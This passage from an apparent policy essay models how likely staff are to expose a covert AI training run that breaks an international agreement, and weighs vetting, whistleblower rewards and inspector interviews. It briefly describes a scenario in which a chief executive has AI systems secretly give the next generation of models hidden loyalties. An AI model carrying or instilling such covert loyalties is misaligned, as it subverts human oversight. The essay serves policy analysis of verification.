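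Inspectors of an AI agreement, and the intelligence services helping them, would be in a position more like Moscow's than a newspaper reader's, because they would know what to look for and could approach people in private. The spies passed on secrets while they worked at Los Alamos, so turnover among the half a million workers contributed little to the leaks. This fits the model, in which a few willing insiders matter more than many ignorant outsiders.

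### What a determined state would change

A government planning a covert run would try to change every number in the model. It could divide the work so that few people know its purpose, forbid them to leave, and select and watch them to lower q, each person's yearly chance of talking. If it tells only 100 people, lets none of them leave, and brings q down to 0.01%, the chance of exposure over two years is about 2%.

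The most effective of these measures is probably vetting staff, which can remove much of the risk at once if most of it comes from a small minority who would object to the project. The Manhattan Project rejected a huge number of applicants for Hanford and Oak Ridge. Its official history credits secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and much less to the threat of punishment. Engineers who believed a rival country was cheating too could have similar motives for keeping a covert run secret. A company that broke an agreement for profit would have more trouble inspiring such loyalty.

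Pay can help, especially if most of it comes at the end. A promise of $10 million after two years gives people a reason to keep quiet until then, but little reason afterwards.

With the rates in the top row of the table, banning departures only cuts the chance of exposure from 64% to 33%, because the people who would have left still know about the run. The ban may also make them angrier. Similarly, Grimes expects conspiracies that get rid of their own members to cause panic and disunity among those who remain. Outsiders might also notice if several well-known model builders stopped publishing, changing jobs and travelling abroad around the same time. Reports that DeepSeek's owner was holding employees' passports reached the press within weeks of the company's sudden fame.

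Secrecy also slows the work. OpenAI needed close cooperation between teams to train GPT-4.5, and many good researchers would refuse to work in isolation for years. A state can accept a slower project if it believes everyone else has stopped.

Hiding the machines may be harder than hiding the research. An Oak Ridge construction worker who described the buildings gave away little, because few people knew what such a plant was for. But an electrician who told inspectors where a secret data centre was would give them almost everything they need. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre under water to avoid detection by satellite. It might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, whose staff could then inform on it.

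### When fewer people need to know

N falls as AI systems do more of the research. If 20 people could do what 200 do now, and the other assumptions behind the table's top right cell stayed the same, the chance of exposure would fall from 64% to 10%. OpenAI's staff have already said they could retrain GPT-4 with a far smaller team than the one that built it.

In the extreme case, only one or two people might know about a secret training run. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes a chief executive who directs an AI workforce to give the next generation of models secret loyalties without any other human knowing. People would still have to build and power the data centre, but they wouldn't need to know which model was being trained there.

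Baker and colleagues agree that automation would weaken checks that rely on staff, but they expect some people to remain as managers, data-centre workers and overseers of the finished systems. They also suggest that an agreement could require AI systems working as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Someone could train this behaviour out of the model or never put it in, but that person would know about the violation and could report it. This safeguard is much weaker if the same person ordered the run.

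### Using staff to check an agreement

Proposals for verifying AI agreements try to raise q. Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers among the methods a government can use without the suspected country's permission. They recommend anonymous channels, legal support, financial rewards and job protection across borders. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent, since it pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who had reported Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the bank agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016.

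An award of that size would compete even with the pay Meta offered in 2025. However, the award would be a share of a fine, and a state that had broken an agreement would be unlikely to pay one, so the other members would probably have to fund the awards.

A suspect government can stop its engineers from reaching any reporting channel, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. In Baker and colleagues' more developed version, inspectors would meet employees routinely, so that a meeting would not mark anyone as an informant. They would show employees some of their employer's declarations in confidence. An engineer who remembered a cluster running in March could then report that a declaration listing it as idle was false. Inspectors would ask only a narrow range of questions, to protect business secrets. Interviews might also draw information from people who never meant to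 reveal it, since a group has to agree on a lie and tell it consistently.

Baker and colleagues, writing for the American research organisation RAND, say that these methods are simple and ready to use, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They count the methods as three of six layers of verification, alongside devices on or near the chips. People can also expose attempts to cheat the devices, since altering a chip design, for instance, normally leaves a paper trail and requires several approvals.

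The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligent AI, puts more emphasis on the witnesses' safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes guaranteed asylum, reporting channels that work under intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places. It rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as feasible within a year. That seems optimistic for the channels, since a determined state can watch 100 people very closely. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort with its intelligence services. It notes that governments may need a separate agreement for AI whistleblowing to count as grounds for asylum.

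Existing law offers much less. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) found that AI staff had no dedicated protection and had to rely on patchy state laws. California has since passed SB 53, but it does not list an international inspectorate among the recipients of protected reports.

Turnover would matter more than it does in the simple model if inspectors could interview people who leave, because each departure would give them another person to ask. If they interviewed each of the 66 people who left the team of 200, and each interview had a 5% chance of revealing the run, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 97%. At Anthropic's departure rate, it would be 87%. If each interview had only a 1% chance, the figures would be 48% and 33%. But inspectors would have to know whom to interview. DeepSeek's contributor lists would be a good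 start, but a state planning a covert run would stop publishing them.

### Why people disagree about exposure

Those who expect exposure can argue that one convincing witness is enough to reveal the run, so the violator has to keep everyone quiet for the whole project. Current models take hundreds of people to build, and the leaks from OpenAI suggest that groups of that size don't stay silent for two years. Foreign intelligence services would also be looking for the run and could offer informants money and asylum. The violator could never be sure that nobody had talked, just as the Americans didn't know about the spies at Los Alamos. That uncertainty might deter a government even if the real chance of exposure were only 20%.

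Skeptics would answer that all of this evidence comes from projects in which people could leave freely or had little reason to keep the secret. A state can choose whom it tells, and at least 360,000 former workers didn't expose the Manhattan Project to the public, mostly because they didn't know enough. The violator can also deny a single report, and other governments may prefer to believe the denial if the alternative is to abandon the agreement. The model may already exist by the time a second witness confirms the report.

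The two sides are mostly describing different projects. A company in California that trained a forbidden model with an ordinary team would probably be found out, whether or not many of its people left. A government that used 50 carefully chosen engineers might well go undetected, especially if AI did much of the work. Neither case is much reason for an agreement to rely on ordinary turnover, and the second suggests that inspectors should focus mostly on the data centres and the people who build and supply them.

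### Exposure and the spread of know-how

Anyone who leaves a lab could become a witness for inspectors, but could also be hired by another lab. RAND researchers note that insights into better training methods are hard to keep secret because they are partly in people's heads and can leak through conversation.

Staff turnover seriously weakens an agreement that limits the computation used in one training run, because a lab that hires someone with better methods can train a stronger model without exceeding the limit. Know-how also spreads as soon as the person starts work, whereas the chance that the same person exposes a covert run builds up slowly. At OpenAI's departure rate and a q of 0.1%, two years of departures put 66 people's know-how within rivals' reach but give only a 7% chance of exposure.

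A government could slow the spread of training knowledge by making it harder for model builders to change labs. But if it did this by keeping them in their old jobs, inspectors would have fewer witnesses outside the employer's daily control. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a country was restricting movement to contain know-how or to hide a training run.

The two goals conflict less if people can leave a lab without joining another. A witness needs to tell inspectors only the facts about a run, not how to train a model. An agreement could provide for former staff to be paid to stay out of the field for a year or two and be available for interviews. This would resemble garden leave, except that the inspectorate would have to pay, because people paid by their old employer have a reason to protect it. At $1 million per person per year, the 70 person-years in the example would cost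 $70 million, about a seventh of what OpenAI spent on its final training runs in 2024.
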